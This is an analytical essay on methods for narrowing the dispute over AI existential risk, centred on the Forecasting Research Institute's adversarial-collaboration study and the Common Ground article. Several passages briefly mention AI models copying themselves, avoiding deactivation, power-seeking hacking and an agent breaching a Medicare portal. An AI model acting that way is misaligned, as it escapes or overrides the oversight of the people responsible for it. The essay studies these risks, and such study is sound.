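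An accelerationist and a risk advocate could accept both these figures and the panel's forecasts of catastrophe. Rapid progress would then bring ten more years of life and an extra 8% chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Counted only in years of life, the gain looks larger, because ten years would lengthen an 85-year life by about 12%. Even if the disaster killed everyone and took half a lifetime from each person, an extra 8% chance of it would take away about 4% of a life on average. This comparison assumes that the whole world would gain as much as the United States. The risk advocate could reply that the calculation leaves out future generations, and that nobody asked the victims whether they would accept the risk. More accurate forecasts would change the figures but would not answer either objection.

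Forecasting can do more when people draw opposite conclusions from the same facts, provided they commit themselves in advance. After the Riemann proof, each camp could explain why the result supported its view. Before the proof, the institute could have asked panellists for two estimates of catastrophic risk, one assuming that AI would prove the hypothesis by 2027 and one assuming that it would not. Anyone who gave the same estimate for both would have implied that the proof had no bearing on the risk, and could not sensibly have treated it later as a warning or a reassurance.

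Forecasting helps the two sides most with agreeing on what would count as evidence. The Millennium Prize question shows how much work this takes, but opponents who accept its rules have to accept the same answer. Finding a question that matters to both sides is harder than agreeing on how to answer one. In 2022, the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term questions, so the answers could reveal little about which group was right about extinction. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people with very different estimates of the risk to look for near-term questions that would change their minds.

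## Has adversarial collaboration narrowed the gap?

Those 22 people argued for two months and finished almost as far apart as they began, though they learned a good deal about what they disagreed on. Their study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree first agree on the questions or tests that bear on their dispute, then do research together. They had far more time and help than the participants in the 2022 tournament, so their failure to persuade each other is better evidence that the disagreement is deep.

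### How opponents do research together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design one study together, and each side states what its theory predicts before anyone sees the results. Many teams also appoint a researcher with no stake in the outcome as arbiter, to settle disputes about procedure or analyse the data. In an ordinary scientific dispute, each side runs its own experiments and publishes replies to the other's. Researchers can choose the methods most likely to favour their theory, often without noticing, and the exchange can go on for decades.

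Psychologists used adversarial collaboration before it had a name. In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had got conflicting results on whether people do better at goals they have helped to set. With a mediator, they designed new experiments together and traced much of the difference to the instructions they had given participants. Erez had told people their goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them.

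Daniel Kahneman made adversarial collaboration famous. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, studied a common error in which people think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women fit each description. The two men agreed on the experiments but interpreted the results differently.

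Outcomes like this are common. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About a third said they had changed their beliefs, about a quarter said they had not, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One remarked that people do not change their minds much: "They just open them a little wider." Most thought the method was harder than ordinary research but produced better work. These results are probably too favorable, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project.

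A study of political rigidity shows how opponents can agree on a result and still disagree about what it means. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together supporters of three theories: that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, that the two are equally rigid, and that people at both extremes are the most rigid. The team listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and kept only how far people change a belief after seeing evidence about it. A colleague who had not taken a side in print analysed the data from 6,181 Americans.

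Conservatives and people with extreme views changed their beliefs less, but the differences were tiny, at most about 1.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100 for a typical difference in ideology. Everyone on the team accepted the numbers. But they had deliberately not decided in advance how large a difference would matter, so they acknowledged that supporters of either theory could see the result as a success.

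Tests of consciousness theories have been similarly inconclusive. In 2025 a large consortium published experiments on two leading theories, designed with supporters of both. The brain recordings contradicted important predictions of each theory, but supporters did not abandon either one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another such project, explains why a decisive test is hard to design. When theories are about different things, supporters may have to add assumptions before their theory predicts anything about a shared experiment. They then have little confidence in the prediction, and the experiment may concern something peripheral to the theory. The AI dispute has the same problem, because a theory about what superintelligence would do may imply very little about what happens by 2030.

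AI may at least reduce the work that adversarial collaboration takes. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute over whether members of minority groups stand out to observers. But even if AI can propose a test quickly, opponents still have to accept it as fair.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its AI study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the team's article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

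The institute recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on other or related risks from the 2022 tournament. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator.

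The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over a large and prosperous human population would not count.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
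|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned** | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| **Sceptics** | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, while five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. But three of the six concerned members who lowered theirs said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which came out just before the study. Only some of the convergence was therefore due to the discussion.

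Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap:

1. The two groups had not engaged with each other enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They disagreed about matters wider than AI, such as which kinds of argument to trust.

### Did they understand each other?

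At the end of the study, the institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants said the best sceptical arguments were that killing every human is hard, many things would have to go wrong and there was little direct evidence of the danger. The sceptics said the best arguments for concern were that AI was advancing fast, alignment was difficult and competition might make companies careless. These summaries mostly matched each side's own arguments, so Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement.

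The sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments was not a perfect match for the group's own. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that it left out the first argument on the group's list, that humanity's survival depends on many things going right. The sceptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to say that a very dangerous possibility calls for caution even if it is unlikely. This may matter a good deal, because the missing argument is about probability, and anyone who thinks the other side is mainly urging caution can agree that caution is wise without changing a forecast.

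### How to measure a crux

To test whether different expectations for 2030 explained the gap, participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk that each person's forecasts implied if the event did not happen.

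A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's mind. An event that would terrify a forecaster is a poor crux if the forecaster is almost sure it will not occur. The institute's first measure, the value of information, takes account of both the size of the change and its probability. Let *r* be a person's current estimate of the risk and *c* the chance they give to the crux. If the crux happens, their estimate becomes *r*₁, and if it does not, *r*₀. Then

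value of information = *H*(*r*) − [*c* × *H*(*r*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*r*₀)],

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). *H* measures uncertainty. It is zero for someone who is sure of the answer and highest for someone at 50%, so the formula gives the amount of uncertainty that a person expects the crux to remove. The institute usually reports it as a percentage of *H*(*r*), the amount that a perfectly reliable oracle would remove.

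Some cruxes do not narrow the gap at all. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data, a sceptic with the alias Eve gives a 15% chance to a wave of costly, harmful cyberattacks that rely on AI. Her estimate of the risk is 3% whether or not the attacks happen, so the question has no value to her in estimating it.

The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people can expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer.

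| Invented example | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk now** | 20% | 0.12% | 19.88 points |
| **Risk if the crux happens** | 26% | 0.75% | 25.25 points |
| **Risk if it does not happen** | 16% | 0.05% | 15.95 points |
| **Chance that it happens** | 40% | 10% | |

By the concerned forecaster's odds, the expected gap is 0.4 × 25.25 + 0.6 × 15.95, or about 19.7 points. By the sceptic's odds, it is 0.1 × 25.25 + 0.9 × 15.95, or about 16.9. The gap is now 19.9, so the concerned forecaster expects the answer to make almost no difference, while the sceptic expects it to narrow the gap quite a lot, by about 3 points.

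The two results differ because consistent forecasters never expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. The concerned forecaster's possible estimates of 26% and 16% average out to 20% by her own odds, so she expects a net change only in the sceptic's estimate, which has very little room to move. By the sceptic's odds, her estimate will probably fall, to 17% on average.

The institute has to choose one set of odds, so it takes the geometric mean of the two. Odds of 2 to 3 and 1 to 9 combine to give a probability of about 21%, and the expected gap becomes 17.9 points. The institute does not measure the gap in points, however, because it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. For two estimates *a* and *b*, it measures disagreement as

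*D*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × log(odds of *a* ÷ odds of *b*).

The value of discrimination is the current *D* minus the average *D* after the answer is known, with each possible answer weighted by its combined odds. In the example, resolving the crux would remove about 10% of the disagreement by this measure, and roughly the same share of the gap in points.

### The best cruxes the participants found

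The best real crux would remove only about 5% of the gap. This crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Two versions of this question were the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a sceptic.

The pair in the middle of the ranking, with the aliases Yael and Blake, began 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% and Blake's from 0.20% to 0.22%, which would widen the gap. If METR did not find them, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Weighting the two outcomes gives an expected narrowing of roughly one percentage point. The crux brings the pair closer mainly because Yael would be reassured if METR did not find the abilities, whereas most people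 probably imagine a frightening discovery converting the sceptics.

The next table gives the median answers for this question and several others.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned, sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR finds the dangerous abilities** | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| **Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk** | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
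| **The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5%** | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| **Two major powers are at war for a year** | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| **Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment** | 5%, 5% | 2%, 24% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| **AI solves new mathematical problems** | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not describe any one person.)

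For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group would be greatly reassured, but the median sceptic would not change their view at all. Learning whether this had happened would therefore increase the disagreement, with an expected increase of about 10% for the median pair.

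Rosenberg and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation for this than tribalism. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something that would convince you too. You have less reason to think so about people whose reasoning already seems wrong to you. The explanation is sensible, but it also means neither group can easily learn from the other's experts.

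Several common topics of public debate turned out to be useless as cruxes. It made no difference to the median member of either group whether the American economy grows by 4% a year, AI writes popular apps, or the government requires testing before release.

The institute also asked a longer-term question, which divided people within the groups as well as between them: how would a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy before 2070 affect the chance of catastrophe? Ten of the 22 participants said it would make catastrophe more likely and eight said less likely. Some thought such growth would prove that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would prove that people could control it. The concerned group split six to five. Drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts is a sign of a frame conflict, but here the people who did so were often on the same side.

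Mathematically, forecasters with extreme estimates also have to expect that almost no crux will change their minds much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk is already a 0.1% risk.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreement when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters, including cases in which AI causes the population to fall by half or average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10.

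| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 2100** | 35% | 7.6% |
| **2100 to 2200** | 3% | 12% |
| **2200 to 3023** | 1% | 20% |
| **At any time in the thousand years** | 40% | 30% |

(The figures are medians, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

The sceptics evidently thought AI was unsafe, but they expected trouble to come later and to take forms that people could survive. On the narrower question of whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median estimate was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. The groups' agreement about the next thousand years therefore depends partly on combining different fears.

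The two groups differ on timing despite having similar expectations about intelligence. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when the institute asked them to estimate when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and societies that might choose not to deploy what they had built. This is close to the normal-technology view that bottlenecks outside the laboratory set the pace. It also fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that people mostly disagree about forecasts and causes.

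People who agree about the risk over the next thousand years could still disagree about what to do now, because they may expect the danger at different times. Someone who expects it in 2045 has a reason to slow down today, while someone who expects it in 2450 can leave most of the work to people who will understand the technology better.

### Which arguments to trust

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups "often talk past each other", and trace this to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate predictions usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that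 AI would end a species hundreds of thousands of years old, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something cleverer than themselves.

One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, called the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose five things matter, such as whether alignment works and whether governments react in time, and both sides give each of them even odds of going well. Under default-success, all five have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, so its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Under default-failure, all five have to go right to prevent one, so the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. Two people who agree on the odds of each factor can therefore differ by 94 percentage points on the odds of catastrophe.

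This looks like a frame conflict, since each group takes its own starting point for granted and thinks the other has to prove its case. But whether one failure is enough for a catastrophe is partly an empirical question. The two groups could go through the five things one at a time and ask what would happen if only that one went wrong. The institute did not ask participants to do this systematically, or ask how they would react if several cruxes happened together.

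Readers of the institute's announcement questioned whether the disagreement was about worldview. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only when they are about AI, which would be special pleading. Another thought that people who predict a break with history have to offer a theory, since they can't just point to the past as people who predict continuity can. A third replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade skilled forecasters strongly suggests its argument is too weak.

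The last point would be stronger if the sceptics had shown skill at long-range questions about AI, but superforecasters' record is mostly on short-range questions. Researchers could test whether the two groups have different styles of reasoning by giving them arguments of the same length about unrelated subjects, such as the far future of the climate, and comparing how persuasive each group finds them.

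### How far to trust the study

With eleven people on each side, one unusual participant can shift a median. The institute's own analysis could not reliably rank many of the cruxes, so the small effect of the best crux is more believable than its exact rank.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported work on AI risk, funded the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The institute also asked the sceptics to read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, and arranged for them to question experts on the subject. If these arrangements favoured either side, they favoured the concerned group. That is a reason to doubt that the concerned participants were typical experts, but it also makes it more striking that the sceptics barely changed their views.

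The choice of sceptics matters more for the wider debate. They were mostly superforecasters whom the institute had picked partly for being collaborative, and none represented accelerationism. Several said even their own low estimates were worrying. One thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". An accelerationist would probably disagree, and hardly any of the study's questions were about the people who would die because of delay.

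The forecasts may also be unreliable. One question concerned two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for the risk after such incidents when they spent ten minutes on the question. Their median was 17% when they spent an hour on a more careful version, which was lower than their estimate of the risk without the incidents. Some may have concluded that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. Whatever the reason, a measure based on such answers cannot be very precise.

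People may also misjudge what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would do little to change their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts because politicians had started paying attention. If this is typical, the 5% figure could understate how much real events will narrow the gap.

A more basic objection is that many people have no single probability to give. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and picking a number in between would hide how little anyone knows. Someone who can only say that the risk from AI is between 1% and 30% cannot use the institute's formulas as they stand.

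### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the study's questions close in 2030, but some have effectively been answered. AI now regularly solves new mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. Neither group expected it to change their estimates of the danger much, and the concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if it happened. Yudkowsky reacted very differently and took the Riemann proof as a warning, although he and the median participant may just disagree.

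The questions about dangerous behaviour are harder to judge. A question about power-seeking lists hacking of the kind seen in the Hugging Face attack, but the answer is yes only if the developer also tried to disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $10 million. The attack also doesn't settle the question about METR, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things in the wild. A reader had commented on Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post that one of the study's criteria was much harder than the others, because a model built for specialised hardware would need the skills of a whole team of engineers to meet it.

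Even if METR's answer were a clear yes, most of the gap would remain. The participants forecast that the median sceptic would move to 1% and the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The institute could easily check whether they would really react that way by asking the same 22 people again now.

No later adversarial collaboration on AI risk seems to have matched this one in depth. The closest recent work, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed audience members at Harvard before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, and said how confident they were and how much priority the problem deserved. A survey like this can measure whether an argument changes listeners' views,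 but the speakers did not have to agree on a test or say what would change their own minds. Soares also co-wrote the book under discussion.

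## Can frame reflection make the dispute workable?

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents look for a test they can both accept. Schön and Rein proposed that opponents design a policy together instead, and examine their frames as the work exposes them. *Frame Reflection* argues that the people who have to design and run a programme can sometimes resolve disputes that look hopeless in debate or negotiation. An official who opens a shelter, for example, soon finds out whether people will sleep there, and she cannot ignore a result that conflicts with her frame as easily as a debater could.

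### The procedure

Frame reflection has four steps, which people usually have to repeat:

1. Opponents take a practical problem that both need to solve and draft a policy for it.
2. They try the policy, or show it to the people it affects, and notice where it meets resistance.
3. They ask which of their own assumptions led them to expect something else, and how the situation looks to the people resisting.
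4. They revise the policy and, if necessary, the frame behind it.

Schön and Rein compared making a policy to a conversation, so they called resistance to the policy "back talk". Luhan and Gregory (2013), in *Across Disciplines*, quote their reason for valuing it: "We discover our frames in becoming aware of what resists them." But designers will learn nothing from the resistance if they blame it on users' ignorance and only advertise the same policy more skilfully.

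Suppose the two planners who disagreed about the slum street have to produce one plan for it. They offer every family a dry new flat across town, and most families refuse. When the planners ask why, they learn that old people rely on their neighbours for meals and parents rely on grandparents for child care. The planner who saw blight can now support rebuilding the street one staircase at a time, with each family moving next door while the work goes on. Her plan has changed more than her frame, since she may still think of the old buildings as diseased, but the city can start building.

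### The cases in the 1994 book

Schön and Rein illustrated the idea with three programmes: early retirement in Germany, help for homeless people in Massachusetts, and Project Athena, a large experiment with computers in undergraduate teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

At MIT, the back talk came from users, who, according to Luhan and Gregory, refused to adopt the new computing arrangement in the way its designers intended. Back talk can also take the form of loopholes. German firms found that they could dismiss workers at 59, and the workers would draw unemployment benefit for a year and then an early pension. Unemployment insurance thus became a way to pay for retirement. The designers of the Massachusetts programme revised their frame the most. Schön and Rein concluded that the designers had to rethink "the very meaning of the problem of homelessness".

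These cases are encouraging, but they are easier than the disputes over abortion and welfare that prompted the theory. Nobody at MIT objected to the design of a computer network as strongly as people who consider abortion murder object to abortion, and everyone working on the Massachusetts programme presumably wanted fewer people to be homeless. The designers also had programmes to run, so they could not walk away from the problem as a debater can. Schön and Rein chose the cases themselves and told them as stories, and Braun warns that an analyst telling a success story may be tempted to play down whatever was ambiguous or failed.

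### A missed opportunity in the Netherlands

The Dutch dispute over integrating immigrants was closer to a real controversy, and the Blok committee missed the opportunity for frame reflection. Its conclusion that integration had been a total or partial success only restarted the argument. Scholten and van Nispen attribute the failure to the committee's study design.

Dutch governments had changed their idea of integration several times. They first saw immigrants as temporary workers who should keep their own culture so that they could return home. Later they saw them as permanent minorities in a multicultural society, then as individuals who needed work and schooling, and finally as newcomers who should adopt Dutch norms. A policy of supporting immigrants' own cultures could therefore succeed by the standards of one decade and fail by those of another. The research institute that reviewed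 the evidence for the committee warned against judging old policies by new goals. It also reported that the results on culture were weaker than those on education.

The committee wrote its own definition of integration and measured progress against it. It interviewed former ministers, civil servants, researchers and minority organisations, and held public hearings in four cities. But it used these meetings mainly to check the institute's findings and did not ask people what they meant by integration or why their ideas about it had changed.

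Afterwards, most parties published papers setting out their positions on integration, which made their frames easier to see. The government did not change its conclusion. It accepted that many immigrants had integrated wholly or partly, but said that those who had not were decisive for its view.

Scholten and van Nispen think the committee should have studied the competing frames themselves. It could have asked, for example, how each one related to the welfare state or whether the Netherlands should be a country of immigration. That would have been a better study, but it might not have resolved much. Before the final report appeared, representatives of two governing parties had decided to call the policy a failure whatever the committee found. One committee member had already quit, partly under pressure from his own party. People who have taken a public position and face an election have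 little to gain from examining their assumptions.

### Less risk without a shared idea of risk

A long dispute in Chattanooga, Tennessee, ended better. Residents of Alton Park, a mostly African American neighbourhood next to heavily polluted industrial land, spent decades in litigation and open conflict over the environmental effects of a chemical plant, then held a ten-year dialogue with the company. *Frame Changes and the Management of Intractable Conflicts* (Shmueli, Elliott and Kaufman, 2006) reports that the plant became safer and cleaner and that the neighbourhood gained other benefits. The two sides still had fundamentally different ideas of what counted as a risk.

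The residents had also blocked the clean-up of a polluted stream for more than a year. The clean-up required storing tons of tar-like waste temporarily at the coking plant that had produced it, and residents feared the waste would stay there. They accepted the project after forming an advisory panel to review the procedures in detail. The panel gave residents a way to check on the company, so it did not have to persuade them that the company was trustworthy.

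Shmueli and colleagues distinguish several kinds of frame, some of which change much more easily than others.

| What the frame concerns | How readily it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Who we are** | Rarely in the short term, and agreement does not seem to require it | People in southern Israel opposed a national landfill because they refused to be the country's rubbish dump |
| **What our opponents are like** | With good direct contact | Residents of Cleveland took six months to see business representatives as partners in reducing air pollution |
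| **Who has power and how to use it** | Slowly, as people see cooperation work | Alton Park's residents joined city planning after watching it help other neighbourhoods for a decade |
| **What is dangerous** | Sometimes hardly at all | The chemical plant in Chattanooga became safer anyway |

The successful dialogues had two advantages that the Dutch committee lacked. People met repeatedly over months or years, and they were trying to change a particular place, where each side could see whether the other had kept its word.

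### Four objections

One objection is that nobody can judge frames from a neutral position. If every standard of success belongs to some frame, a facilitator who calls one frame better is only promoting her own. Schön and Rein answered that people can criticise a frame from within by asking whether it is consistent with itself and with new evidence. They wanted the participants to do this rather than an outside expert. This answer is good but incomplete, because the Dutch parties disagreed about which evidence mattered. It works best when an event counts as a failure in every frame. For example, few people in any camp would defend an AI agent's breach of a Medicare portal, though the camps draw different lessons from it.

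Braun objects on political grounds that resolving a conflict can stabilise an unfair arrangement. Before the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, women's organisations disagreed about whether to present reproductive rights as part of population policy. Moderates presented them that way from inside the process while radicals applied pressure from outside, and the conference gave women's rights a prominent place in its programme. Radical critics had warned that tying these rights to population policy would reinforce the idea that overpopulation caused poverty, and some later denounced the programme for separating women's rights from poverty and inequality.

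The same could happen with AI. A company can keep training models while the talks continue, so a long, thoughtful dialogue that changes nothing would suit it. But people can talk and apply pressure at the same time, as the women's organisations did. Alton Park's residents once caught rats in public housing and released them at hearings in city hall. Frame reflection is a poor substitute for such pressure, but it may help people use the opportunity it creates.

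Committed advocates also have little reason to reflect on their frames. *From Policy "Frames" to "Framing"* describes framing as tied to people's identities. To change frames, someone who has given up a career to warn about AI, or invested a fortune in building it, would have to reconsider much more than a forecast. Shmueli and colleagues accept that reframing is risky for the people involved, and suggest that it may require a change in circumstances that rewards them for considering another view. Podcast guests usually lack that incentive, unlike a legislator who needs three more votes.

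The evidence is also thin. Shmueli and colleagues admit that researchers know more about how frames affect conflicts than about how to change them, and that researchers do not know whether particular interventions produce particular changes. Dodge and Metze classified only 14 of their 68 articles as studies of how people make sense of a policy together in conversation, the approach closest to frame reflection. A ten-year dialogue does not fit into a controlled experiment, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much of Chattanooga's progress came from the talks and how much from the city's wider recovery.

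### The joint article

The nearest thing to frame reflection between the AI camps began at a two-day workshop that CSET held in July 2025. Participants included Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, and Thomas Larsen, co-author of *AI 2027*. The participants tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised when they could not. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, later drafted a statement of what the two groups shared. Larsen, Kapoor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Arvind Narayanan rewrote it with him until it represented all their views.

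The result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025 and has eleven points of agreement. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", which the six define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the points with the remaining disagreements.

| Subject | What they agreed | What they left open |
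|---|---|---|
| **AI before strong AGI** | It will be a normal technology that spreads gradually | How soon this period will end |
| **Strong AGI within a decade** | It would not be a normal technology | Whether it will happen, and whether a laboratory could build it without long feedback from the real world |
| **Benchmarks** | AI will probably match experts on most existing tests within a few years | How much this reveals about real work |
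| **Reliability** | In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Whether such flaws will last about a decade or much longer |
| **Importance** | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
| **Alignment** | It is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could contain a superhuman system |
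| **Critical systems** | Today's AI should not control them autonomously | Whether a well-tested future system could |
| **Transparency** | Companies should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their systems | Nothing stated |
| **Government** | It should build the expertise to follow AI | Nothing stated |
| **Everyday use** | Spreading AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
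| **Secret progress** | Rapid, secret gains in capability would be dangerous, and governments should look out for them | Whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion |

The two groups mostly agreed about what governments should do now, even though they mostly disagreed about the future. Schön and Rein would have hoped for this outcome, but the six wrote an article rather than a law, so nobody was bound by what they agreed on.

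### Did any frame move?

An earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor provides a starting point for comparison. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side disputed six ideas that it attributed to them:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.
- AI progress has strict speed limits.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
- Control without alignment is enough to manage the risk.
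- People can label some risks speculative and give them low priority.
- People should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

The joint article barely changed the dispute over speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected real-world feedback to limit the pace of progress, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues still expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automated AI research. The two groups also still disagreed about control, because the *AI 2027* side thought it would fail as systems became increasingly superhuman.

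The two sides came closer on speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect an intelligence explosion, but they agreed that governments should watch for a secret one. This is a small change in what they would do about the risk, not necessarily in how likely they thought it was. They may also have held this view all along, since the list of six ideas was their opponents' summary.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more useful concession when they accepted that their framework would have failed, or stopped being useful, if someone built and deployed strong AGI within ten years. The *AI 2027* side accepted that AI would be a normal technology until shortly before strong AGI arrived. Each group had therefore tied its frame to something that could happen. In Schön and Rein's terms, part of a controversy had become a disagreement, although neither group had adopted the other's frame.

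One weakness of the concession is that the two groups could look at the same model and disagree about whether it is strong AGI, because Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is a property of a system together with its environment. One reader asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The six said they were still working on measures that could distinguish the two futures in advance.

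A section heading in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide to their framework reads "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another". The joint article suggests that people can still describe the other worldview accurately enough for its holders to sign the description. None of the participants was an accelerationist, and the task may have been easier because they were researchers who already knew and debated one another.

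### The agreement a year later

Some of what the two groups agreed on now looks wrong. The six expected that in early 2029 the world would look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so both groups underestimated it, at least if mathematics counts as science.

The agreement on dates has also weakened. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 when they wrote the article. A year later, the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. That milestone is narrower than strong AGI, but the group expected strong AGI to follow soon after. Narayanan and Kapoor have not made the same shift, although they now describe advanced AI as a transformative technology.

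The policy points have held up better because they did not depend on when strong AGI would arrive. The public urgently needs to know what companies are building if it is a year away, and auditors can still find insecure products even if it is fifty years away.

### Who changes their mind?

Unlike the joint article, public deliberation mostly involves people who have not spent years defending a position. The March 2026 event at Harvard that Kestin and Soares studied suggests how much this matters. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments from academics and people who work on AI safety, and the audience asked questions.

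People who had known little about the subject changed their views the most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A little** | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| **Moderate** | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| **A great deal** | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| **Expert, by their own account** | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

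The groups started with similar estimates, so the less familiar people were not just catching up with the others. The experts' result is weak evidence of a move in the opposite direction, because only two of them changed their estimates. If each was equally likely to go up or down, both would go down a quarter of the time.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but participants chose from seven ranges, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. About three in five gave the same answer both times. The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Participants were also asked to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. The experiment shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates, but not whether the new estimates are more accurate or whether a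 talk by Pinker would have lowered them.

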